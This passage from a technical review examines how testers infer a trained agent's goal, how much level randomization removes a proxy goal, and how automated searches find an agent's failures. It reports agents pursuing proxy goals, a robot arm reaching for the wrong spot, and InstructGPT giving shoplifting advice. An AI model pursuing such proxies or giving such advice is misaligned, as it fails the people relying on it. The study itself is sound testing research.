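In their main example, an agent in a walled grid takes the shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts, then stays there. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, but another square *y* could also be rewarding, as long as it is worth less than *x*. An agent that valued both would pass through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allowed it, which also fits the observed routes. Watching the agent for longer in the same maze would not help, because both explanations predict the same moves.

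When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that *y* is rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11. Since *y* is seven steps closer and the mouse's discount factor is 0.9, *y* must be worth at least 0.9⁷ (about 0.48) times as much as *x*. If the agent still chose *x* when *x* was 10 steps away and *y* was 4, *y* could be worth at most 0.9⁶ (about 0.53) times as much as *x*.

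Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, and more experiments can reduce it. Let *R* be the list of the states' rewards, $P_a$ the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action *a*, and $P_\pi$ the same table for the agent's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

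The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the policy's return from each state, so the condition means that no change of action in any state would improve on the policy. The experimenter knows every term except *R*, so each experiment adds a set of linear inequalities on *R*, and the rewards that satisfy all of them remain possible. Langosco and colleagues compare the ambiguity among these rewards to the one that lets an agent learn a proxy goal in training.

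### Finding every value by repeated halving

An experimenter with unlimited choice can ignore geometry and let the agent jump from any state to any other. Amin and Singh use this freedom as follows:

1. Divide the states into pairs, and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. An optimal agent settles in the better one, so each environment eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. Repeat with the winners until one state is left.
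2. Find the worst state in the same way, keeping the losers.
3. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for good and taking a gamble. The gamble sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α, so it is worth 1 − α on the scale from 0 to 1. If the agent gambles, the state is worth at most 1 − α. If it stays, the state is worth at least that much.
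4. Change the odds to halve the remaining range, and repeat until the range is small enough.

For example, an agent that values a state at 0.3 accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, refuses one with a 25% chance, and accepts one with a 37.5% chance. After these three environments, the tester knows that the state's value is between 0.25 and 0.375.

One environment can test all the states at once, which keeps the number of environments small. For *d* states and a largest permitted error of ε, it grows as

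$$O\big(\log(d/\varepsilon)\big).$$

With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, log₂(10,000) is about 13.3, but the notation leaves out a constant factor, so finding the actual number of environments requires counting the steps. Seven environments reduce 100 candidates for the best state to one (100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2, 1), and seven more find the worst. Seven rounds of gambles then narrow each remaining value to a range of 1/128, or about 0.008. The total is 21 environments, compared with 47 for a million states at the same precision.

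Amin and Singh do not think real experimenters have this much control. The algorithm shows that, if the agent is optimal, testing it in a single environment leaves its goal ambiguous because there are too few experiments.

### Choosing from a limited set of mazes

A more realistic experimenter can add and remove walls but can't make distant squares adjacent. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. The experimenter chooses the maze guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of possible reward functions, whatever the agent does. After observing the agent, the experimenter updates the set of possible reward functions and chooses again.

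A greedy rule does not plan ahead, but it works well here because experiments have diminishing returns. A given observation never eliminates more rewards later in the series than it would have done earlier. Let *V* be an upper bound on the initial volume, and suppose that the best possible strategy uses *n* environments. The greedy rule comes within ε of the reduction which that strategy can guarantee if it uses

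$$n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$$

environments. If *V* is 1, ε is 0.01 and *n* is 10, that is about 46. The guarantee does not mean that the goal will be found. If no available maze separates two reward functions, both remain possible under any strategy.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule with simulated optimal agents on 10-by-10 grids. One random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They compared the rule with two ways of choosing mazes at random and measured the largest error in any square's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

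| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | more than 5 |
| Better of the two random methods, 25 mazes | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice, 16 mazes | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice, 25 mazes | 0.27 |

A minor reward is worth 1, so an estimate with an error of 0.97 could miss one of the five minor squares altogether, while an error of 0.27 is small enough to tell 1 from 0. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because more typical random mazes added no new information. The greedy rule did well even though it was an approximation that considered ten sampled mazes per round and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled reward functions.

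### Choosing levels where the hypotheses disagree

A tester who tries to eliminate as many reward functions as possible can waste experiments on differences that hardly affect behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of measuring exactly how bad a state is when the learner already knows to avoid it. That measurement is worthwhile only for someone who wants to know the reward function for its own sake.

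Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. They pick the environment where even the best policy under current beliefs would have the highest regret, averaged over the reward functions that are still plausible. In one test, an expert had to reach any of three goal squares while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so its behavior did not reveal the other two. Choosing mazes by regret revealed all three goals in three rounds. Randomly generated mazes did not, and some were impossible to solve.

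In more complex simulations, choosing environments helped less consistently. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained new policies on the inferred rewards and scored them on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 100. In unseen versions of a continuous maze, policies scored 71 with chosen environments and 53 with random ones. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they scored 35 with chosen environments and 40 with random ones, with standard errors of more than 10 points.

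Levels where the agent's next move is hardest to predict can reveal nothing about its goal, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid has a "jail" square with no exit, where the agent moves at random because none of its actions matter. When starting squares were chosen for unpredictable actions, every demonstration started in the jail and provided no information about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the starting square that they expect to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. A perturbation tester could make a similar mistake by treating erratic behaviour as a sign that a level is informative.

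Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, apply the idea of expected information to learning what people want from robots. They assume that the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of known features, $R(\xi)=w^\top\Phi(\xi)$, so the method only has to learn the weights *w*. It samples several very different sets of weights that are still plausible and computes the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories *A* and *B* for which a person's answer *I* to "which do you prefer?" should be most informative:

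$$\max_{A,B}\; H(w)-\mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w\mid I)\big].$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An outer search repeats this in different environments, for example with different objects on a table or different road surfaces, and keeps the environment with the most informative pair.

With simulated users, the correlation between true and estimated rewards reached 0.998 in a moon-landing game, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in a navigation task. CRED beat the versions that used random environments, except for one in navigation that also used random routes. Those routes did not have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features. In a study with 25 people, CRED reached a median correlation of 0.78 in navigation after six questions, compared with 0.57 for random routes in random environments. The tabletop medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but this difference was not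 statistically significant.

CRED learns from people's stated preferences and does not observe a trained agent. A perturbation tester could still adapt its search by replacing the sampled weights with candidate goals, such as "go to yellow things" and "go to wedges", and looking for levels where those goals lead to different routes. The agent's choice of route would then replace the person's answer.

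A tester may need only a few environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment can expose differences that the first can't. In the paper's grid experiments, greedy selection needed demonstrations in an average of only 4.3 of several dozen environments to obtain every constraint that the whole set could provide. But the method is designed for a teacher who already knows the true reward, so a tester trying to discover it may need more environments.

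### What remains hidden under other assumptions

Amin and Singh assume that a reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. If it can also depend on the state the agent comes from, environments can't separate as much. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. This is called *potential shaping*. Over an endless trajectory, and as long as Φ is bounded, the additions cancel out except for the first term:

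$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total bonus depends only on where the agent starts, so the optimal policy stays the same in every environment with that discount factor. A tester could never tell whether a mouse values only the cheese or also gets a matching bonus for progress towards it, but doesn't need to know this to predict where the mouse will go.

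*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a more serious ambiguity. When rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function may fit all behaviour in one environment while its values remain almost unconstrained in another where actions have different results. A goal inferred from one set of levels may therefore predict nothing about the agent's behaviour in levels where actions have different results.

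Noisy behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the observer knows the form of the noise. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose better actions more often but never with certainty. How often such an agent chooses the second-best action shows how close that action's value is to the best action's. A single environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, but the agent's action probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves 100 values undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in a second, sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, can determine the rewards up to a constant.

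### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

A trained network is easier to test than a person in one respect, because a tester can start copies of it in every square, repeat each run easily and read its action probabilities directly. But the tester can infer the network's values from those probabilities only if they follow the assumed formula, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they do.

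The assumption that the agent behaves optimally is the hardest to meet. In the halving algorithm, one wrong answer permanently discards the half of the range that contains the true value. An agent that errs in 5% of its choices has only a 70% chance of getting all seven gambles right for a given state. Repeating each test and taking the majority answer would correct random slips but not systematic errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a very mild mistake in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

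The algorithm's unusual environments make such mistakes more likely. An optimal agent accounts for the odds of every gamble, but a network trained in ordinary mazes cannot see that a step has a 37.5% chance of sending it to the best square, and it has never encountered a level that works this way. Its choice would reflect its habits more than the value of the square. Moving walls is a fairer test because the network can see them and has learned to get around them. The tester therefore has to give up some of the freedom that the theorem requires in order to keep the agent competent.

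The theory also assumes that the agent has one fixed reward function. Brown and Young's agents came fairly close to this, since their preferences were mostly consistent. The maze network that went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others is harder to describe this way. The tester can partly check the assumption using the inequalities. If an agent prefers *A* to *B* in one level and *B* to *A* in another, only rewards that make the two equal remain possible. With enough contradictions, only a constant reward is left, and the tester should conclude that no single goal of the assumed form explains the behaviour.

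That form depends on how the tester describes the states. If a state is a square of the five-by-five maze, there are 25 states, and "go to the cheese" is not a possible goal because the description does not include the cheese. Adding the cheese's position makes 625 states, and adding a key's position as well makes 15,625. The halving algorithm needs only 35 environments to reach a precision of 0.01 with this many states. But if the cheese is yellow in every level and the description leaves out colour, the algorithm will assign a precise value to reaching the cheese even if the mouse is only following yellow. Tung and colleagues and Larian and colleagues also start from a given list of features, so their methods share this weakness.

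## How much randomization of an exposed factor is enough?

Once a perturbation test has exposed a factor, such as the position of the cheese, the trainer must decide how often and how widely to vary it. In some experiments, altering 1% or 2% of the training levels removed most of a proxy's influence. Other experiments needed about 10%, and in one maze game small changes failed even when they were frequent. The amount of variation needed depends partly on how much return an agent loses by keeping its proxy and on how close training comes to the best possible return.

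### What the altered levels add

In the original mazes, a mouse that heads for the corner and a mouse that heads for the cheese both get 0.59. Suppose the trainer now puts the cheese in the dead end in a share α of the mazes. There the cheese-seeker gets 0.73 and the corner-seeker gets 0. The average returns are

$$0.59(1-\alpha)+0.73\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad 0.59(1-\alpha),$$

so the cheese-seeker is ahead by 0.73α. If α is 2%, the averages are 0.593 and 0.579. All of this difference comes from the altered mazes.

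Training can easily miss such a small difference, because it rarely finds the very best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They also assume that returns lie between 0 and 1. Let π\* be a policy that is best for the intended goal in every level, and π′ a policy that is best for the proxy in every level. Let Λ be the training distribution and Λ_D its distinguishing levels, which make up a share α. The two policies earn the same in all other levels, so

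$$V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda)-V^R(\pi';\Lambda)=\alpha\big[V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda_D)-V^R(\pi';\Lambda_D)\big]\le\alpha.$$

Every return is between 0 and 1, so the bracket is at most 1. If α is at most ε, then π′ is within ε of the best, and training may stop there.

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that if a share β of the deployment levels is *C*-distinguishing, π′ can fall short by more than *C* in each of them, so its average loss in deployment is more than β*C*. For example, if ε is 0.05, α is 3%, β is 90% and *C* is 0.7, a policy that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.03 on average in training, within the tolerance, but more than 0.63 in deployment.

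The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows only that the proxy can survive. It also doesn't guarantee that the proxy disappears once α exceeds ε. An agent can see which maze it is in, so it might go to the cheese in some altered mazes and to the corner in others. If ignoring the cheese lowers the return by 0.73 each time, the mouse can ignore it in up to a fraction ε/(0.73α) of the altered mazes and still be within ε of the best return. The table gives this maximum share for an ε of 0.01.

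| Altered mazes in training | Average cost of always ignoring the cheese | Altered mazes in which the mouse can still ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | all |
| 2% | 0.015 | 69% |
| 10% | 0.073 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.365 | 3% |

On this reasoning, a proxy should fade gradually as α rises, and trained agents show something similar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels did well in more of the positions, but some still did badly in certain ones. An average score over random positions can hide these failures, so a tester checking a repair should look at the results for each position.

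### How much was enough in experiments

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random in the training levels. Agents trained with random placement in 2% of levels (about 2,000, if they used their usual 100,000) missed the coin far less often when it was moved. More randomization reduced the misses further.

In their maze game, they varied the area instead of the share, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarging that region from size 1 to size 16. Larger regions gave better results in fully random mazes, but the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

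Shah and colleagues also varied the area, but in CoinRun. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They built three games on 13-by-13 grid mazes and used domain randomization to train agents with 0%, 100%, or between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, a distinguishing level has the cheese in a random place. In Keys and Chests, it has ten keys and three chests instead of three keys and ten chests. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and a distinguishing level separates them.

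| Experiment | What the trainer varied | Amount that largely removed the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Share of levels with a random coin position | 2% |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Size of the corner region with cheese | A "quite large" region |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Part of the level where coins appear | Rightmost 20% |
| Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of levels with cheese anywhere | About 10% |
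| Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of levels with more keys than chests | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of levels with cheese and dish apart | About 1% |

### Why the amounts differ

In the CoinRun experiments, the 2% is the share of training levels in which Langosco and colleagues placed the coin away from the end, while the 20% is the stretch at the right end of the level within which Shah and colleagues placed it. Shah and colleagues chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin was at the 80%, 90% or 100% mark. It was therefore away from the end in about two thirds of their training levels, but never by more than 20% of the level's length.

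Small movements were enough in CoinRun but not in the mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the moved cheese to a region around the corner, domain randomization did badly in unrestricted mazes whatever the size of the region. A likely reason is that a mouse that goes to the corner first loses little reward if the cheese is nearby. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a five-step detour reduces the reward by only 0.5%. Training can therefore do little to discourage going to the corner first, even if the cheese is outside the corner in nearly every level. A CoinRun agent that jumps over a coin and runs on to the end loses the whole reward unless it turns back.

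The reward lost by following the proxy may also explain why Cheese on a Dish needed fewer altered levels than the other two grid games. Stepping on the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets nothing. In the other two games, a mouse that visits the corner or gathers spare keys can still earn its reward later.

However, lost reward does not fully explain how much randomization is enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, a CoinRun agent that mostly ignored the coin still picked up 59% of moved coins. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin would lose only about 0.8% of the reward if coins were placed randomly in 2% of the levels, yet randomizing 2% was enough to change what the agents learned. The training settings may have contributed. Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, but nobody has tested whether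 this accounts for the difference.

A proxy that is easier for the network to learn takes more counterexamples to remove. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees a stack of grids, one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra dish grids to favour the proxy. With only one dish grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare, but adding grids made it much more likely to fail.

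How much randomization is needed also depends on the type of network. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes image classifiers trained on pictures in which the location of a white patch indicates the label. An ordinary fully connected network learns this cue and does badly once the patch moves, so it needs training pictures with the patch in random places. A network that processes each part of the picture separately, without using its position, doesn't need this randomization because it cannot learn the cue.

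Models also seem to follow some features regardless of the alternative. The post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to classify texts in which two features always occurred together, such as Spanish with computer code and English with prose. A single strength score for each feature predicted which of the two the model would follow in 92.4% of held-out pairs. If reinforcement learning agents also consistently favor some features over others, a trainer would probably need more altered levels to stop an agent from following a strong feature. The experiment did not vary the number of counterexamples, so it cannot show how many more.

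### Training for longer

Longer training should bring an agent closer to the best return, which lowers ε and therefore the share of distinguishing levels needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents still followed the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. Extra training helped less as the share fell below 0.1%, and at these lower shares even 1,500 million steps did not stop agents from following the dish.

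The agents trained on few distinguishing levels at these shares. Each round of training used 256 new levels, so at 0.1% only about one round in four included a distinguishing level. Over 200 million steps, about 1,600 of the 1.6 million levels were distinguishing. An adversary that selects levels by regret can show the agent these rare levels more often.

Classifiers can stall in a similar way. In *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021), simple linear networks learned a task in which a misleading feature gave the right answer in all but a fraction ν of cases, while other information in the input was enough for perfect accuracy. The networks tended to get stuck for a while at 1 − ν, the accuracy of the misleading feature alone. Someone who saw accuracy level off there could easily have stopped training too early.

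All the shares in the table come from agents that were trained on altered levels throughout. An agent that has already learned a proxy may need a larger share. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training survived a second, but the old preference usually did not reduce the agent's reward in the second stage. Altered levels penalize following the proxy, so their result does not show how long a proxy preference would last on them.

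No percentage works for every game, so a trainer has to try several and run the perturbation test after each. Trying five percentages with eight seeds each takes 40 training runs. That is about 27 hours of GPU time for Cheese in the Corner, where a run takes 40 minutes, and 1,200 hours for CoinRun, where a run takes 30 hours.

### What randomization costs

Varying a factor gives the agent more to learn and leaves fewer ordinary levels in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found little sign that this does harm. In both cheese games, agents did well in ordinary levels whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training. In Keys and Chests, agents did worse in ordinary levels only when all their training levels were distinguishing ones, so that they had never seen a maze with few keys and many chests. A trainer can avoid this by keeping some ordinary levels in training.

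Randomizing several factors is harder, because some proxies fail only when two factors change together. Suppose a mouse goes to anything yellow, and to the corner if nothing is yellow. If the trainer changes the cheese's colour in 10% of the mazes and, independently, its position in 10%, this mouse fails only in the 1% of mazes where both change. Changing each factor in half of the mazes raises that to 25%, but leaves only 25% of the mazes unaltered.

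Randomization can also remove information that the agent will need. If the mouse can see the whole maze, it loses nothing by ignoring the corner, because it can always go straight to the cheese. But suppose it stands at a fork, with the cheese out of sight three steps down one of the two branches. It gets 0.81 if it chooses correctly and 0.43 if it has to turn back. In deployment, the cheese is on the left 95% of the time, so a mouse that always tries the left branch first averages 0.79. A mouse trained with the cheese equally often on each side has no reason to prefer the left, and if it picks at random it averages 0.62.

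Here the trainer should randomize the cheese's position in only some of the mazes. If the cheese is on the left in 90% of the mazes and on a random side in the rest, trying the left first is still the best policy, but the mouse also has to learn to turn back when it finds nothing.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had this kind of useful but unreliable cue. It had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards. The agent's developers suggest training with a wider range of partners, so that it learns to follow selectively. If every training partner moved at random, the agent would have no reason to follow any of them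 and would have to find each order by trial and error.

### Getting the reward right in the altered levels

Randomization removes a proxy only if the reward in the altered levels favours the intended goal. A programmer could have written the maze's reward as "1 for reaching the top right square". This gives the same rewards as "1 for reaching the cheese" while the cheese is in that corner, so nobody would notice the mistake. After the trainer moves the cheese, training on the faulty reward would teach the mouse to ignore the cheese.

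The trainer also has to decide what the intended goal is in cases that never came up before, such as the choice between a red line and a yellow gem, because the reward in the new levels will define the goal in those cases. The altered levels must also be solvable, since a maze with the cheese walled off gives every policy a return of 0.

Where people supply the reward, they may make mistakes in unusual situations. Suppose that, in a share *q* of the altered levels, the reward goes to the proxy by mistake, and that both goals pay the same return *g* when rewarded. The average advantage of the intended goal is then

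$$\alpha g(1-2q).$$

If *q* is 30%, the advantage is 40% of what it would be with a correct reward, so the trainer needs 2.5 times as many altered levels for the same effect. If *q* is 50%, no number of altered levels will help, and if *q* is higher, altered levels strengthen the proxy.

Shah and colleagues discuss a possible case of this in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences. The model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then answered harmful ones the same way. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were quite noisy. If so, adding more harmful questions would not have been enough without clearer instructions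 for the raters.

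## Can failures of a finished agent be searched for automatically?

Randomization can fix an agent's reliance on a factor only after a test has exposed it, and in most of the tests described so far, a person had to suspect the factor first. A program can help find such factors by running the trained agent, without further training, in many levels and collecting those where it fails.

The simplest such program picks levels at random. If the agent fails in a share *p* of episodes, the chance that *N* episodes contain no failure is

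$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}.$$

An agent that fails on average once in 110,000 episodes has a 91% chance of completing 10,000 random episodes without failing, and a 7% chance of completing 300,000. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs about 330,000 episodes.

Random testing is enough to catch a mouse that always heads for the corner, because it fails in most mazes once the cheese can be anywhere. Random testing does badly when a proxy fails only under a rare combination of conditions. Suppose a mouse can find the cheese by any of four cues and fails only when all four mislead it. If the generator makes each cue misleading independently in 10% of mazes, the mouse fails in 1 maze out of 10,000, and a test on 10,000 random mazes has a 37% chance of missing the problem.

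### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues searched for rare failures in two simulated tasks in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). In Driving, the agent steers a racing car around a track whose shape depends on the level, and it fails if the car hits a wall. In Humanoid, the agent has to keep a human-like body standing from a given starting pose, and it fails if the body falls. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median Humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

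The finished agent would fall only about three times in 300,000 episodes, far too few to train a network to predict which starting poses lead to a fall. Earlier versions fell much more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records from the agent's own training, which gave the starting pose, the stage of training and whether the agent fell. To search for failures, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the finished agent only from the pose that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. Rating a pose takes far less computation than simulating an episode.

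| | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |

These figures are medians, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes until a failure. In Humanoid, the time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, rerunning the poses that had caused falls in training, usually beat random testing too. But one of the five Humanoid agents no longer fell from any of those poses, though it still fell from others.

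A search that favours dangerous levels finds failures more often than they would occur in normal use. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues weight each result:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the agent fails in level $x_t$ and 0 otherwise, $p_X$ is the distribution that levels normally come from, and $q$ is the one the tester samples from. A failure in a level that the tester picks ten times as often as normal counts as a tenth of a failure. In Humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

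The method assumes that weak and finished agents fail in related ways. This is plausible for failures like falling over, but less certain for failures caused by following a proxy. An untrained mouse fails mostly because it can't find its way, so a predictor trained on its failures might learn to pick out complicated mazes, whether or not the cheese is in the corner. Uesato and colleagues also searched only among levels that the training distribution could produce. If that distribution always puts the cheese in the corner, the search can't find a level where following the proxy makes the mouse fail.

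### Keeping one failure of each kind

Uesato and colleagues point out that the fastest way to a failure is to run the agent again and again in the single level where it is most likely to fail. A tester who did this would see the same failure many times. *Quality-diversity* search aims for failures that differ. A common version, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Choose a few measurable features of a level, or of the agent's behaviour in it, and divide their range into a grid of cells. This grid is the archive.
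2. Run the agent in some random levels, and store each level in its cell with a score for how badly the agent did.
3. Pick a stored level and change it slightly.
4. Run the agent in the new level, and work out its score and its cell.
5. Store the new level if the cell is empty or if the agent did worse than in the level already there.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Each cell holds the worst failure of its kind found so far. The search keeps a mild failure if its cell was empty, because it compares each level only with similar ones. Later changes may turn the mild failure into a severe one.

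*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared this search with random testing on three tasks, using low total reward as the score. Each method had ten runs of 5,000 tests. MAP-Elites found 30% more failures than random testing in Bipedal Walker, a walking robot, up to 206% more in Lunar Lander and up to 12% more in a taxi game.

The evidence that the failures were more varied is weaker. MAP-Elites filled clearly more cells with failures than random testing only in Lunar Lander, where it filled 189% more. The cells there separated landings by where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling, so the failures were more varied in those two features. But the states in which the failed landings ended were up to 30% less spread out than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down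 in many different places and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

The choice of features therefore matters a lot for proxy detection. If the cells for the mouse record the number of walls and the length of the route, the search could fill the whole archive with mazes where the mouse goes to the corner. If they record the cheese's colour and its distance from the corner, the pattern of failures across the grid could show which of the two matters. But this again requires the tester to think of the factor beforehand.

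In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing behavioural features by hand. They tested three vision-language-action models on ten tasks in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it. Their search varied 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and some colours. For each scene, they compressed the model's internal activity just before its first action to two numbers, which determined which of 10,000 cells the scene belonged to. Scenes that affect the model differently therefore land in different cells, but people can no longer interpret a cell's position.

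Each search had a budget of 3,200 runs, four per scene. A search for high failure rates alone generally found as many usable scenes as the diverse search, but they clustered around a few arrangements. The exception was the most robust of the three models, for which the diverse search found more usable scenes. The models succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs on the original tasks, but in only 55%, 47% and 38% of runs in scenes that the diverse search had found. Zhao and colleagues then trained each model further on its own successful runs from the search and tested it on scenes they had held back. Success rose to 56%, 69% and 82% respectively, so the first model hardly improved.

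In a further test on a real arm, one model's behavior was closer to following a proxy. Before this extra training, the model often moved the gripper to the same empty spot beside the bowl it should have picked up. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern by plotting where the gripper ended up; the success rates alone would not have revealed it. They suspect that the model had overfitted to spatial patterns in its training data.

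### Levels that are impossible or merely hard

A search for low reward also finds levels where no agent could do well, such as mazes with the cheese walled off or very far away. Such levels can fill an archive without revealing anything about the agent's goal.

Researchers can limit the search to levels that some agent can solve. Uesato and colleagues took their starting poses from episodes in which another agent had stayed upright. Zhao and colleagues corrected scenes that contradicted the instruction, for example by moving a bowl back beside the plate if the instruction said it was there. They also set a scene's score to zero if all four runs failed, since the task might be impossible there. Without such precautions, a search can waste most of its runs. When Zhao and colleagues sampled the 25 numbers evenly across their whole permitted range, the models failed so consistently that 3,200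 runs produced only 0, 29 and 179 usable scenes for the three models.

However, the zero-score rule works poorly when an agent follows a proxy. A mouse that always ignores cheese in the dead end fails all four runs, so the rule would discard the clearest evidence of its goal. Even a mouse that fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all four.

Comparing the agent with another policy avoids this problem. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a football-playing system that had trained for 45 days. They sorted levels into 160 cells by the ball's position on the pitch and scored each level by estimated regret, which training methods also use to choose levels. In about 90% of the levels they found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero from the same position, so a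 better result was possible.

*Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, can instead compare the agent's results on two versions of a level. It counts a failure as a bug only if the agent solves a level but fails an easier version of it. This method found over 100 bugs in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A mouse that reaches cheese six steps away in the corner but misses cheese two steps away in a side passage would meet the same criterion. The tester needs to know which level is easier but doesn't need to know the best possible return.

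Testing a modified version of the agent can also show which failures were avoidable. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) examines whether a modified version of a car's planning system would have avoided each crash. Changing the planner would have avoided around half of the failures.

Some failures on the list may be caused by mistakes in the test. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) examined every failed episode of two robot systems in one benchmark and traced 121 of 173 failures for one system, and 135 of 206 for the other, to the benchmark rather than the robot's policy. A tester should check for errors in the test before sorting the remaining failures into wrong goals and broken skills.

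### From a failing level to the responsible factor

The search produces a list of failing levels, each of which may differ from an ordinary level in many ways. Samvelyan and colleagues interpreted their list by watching the highest-scoring levels. They saw TiZero pass to offside players, shoot into its own goal and fail to stop opponents who ran slowly with the ball. The last failure suggests that the opponent's speed matters, but confirming this would take a test that changes only the speed.

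*Delta debugging*, a method from software engineering, makes this step systematic. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the method's result as a set of circumstances that are all relevant to the failure. For the mouse, the tester lists the differences between a maze where it fails and a similar maze where it succeeds, splits the list in half, and builds a maze with each half of the changes. If the mouse still fails in one of these mazes, the tester continues with that half. Otherwise, the tester tries smaller groups of changes, both on their own and by undoing them in the failing maze. The process stops when undoing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) point out in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that the result is not necessarily the smallest set that would cause the failure.

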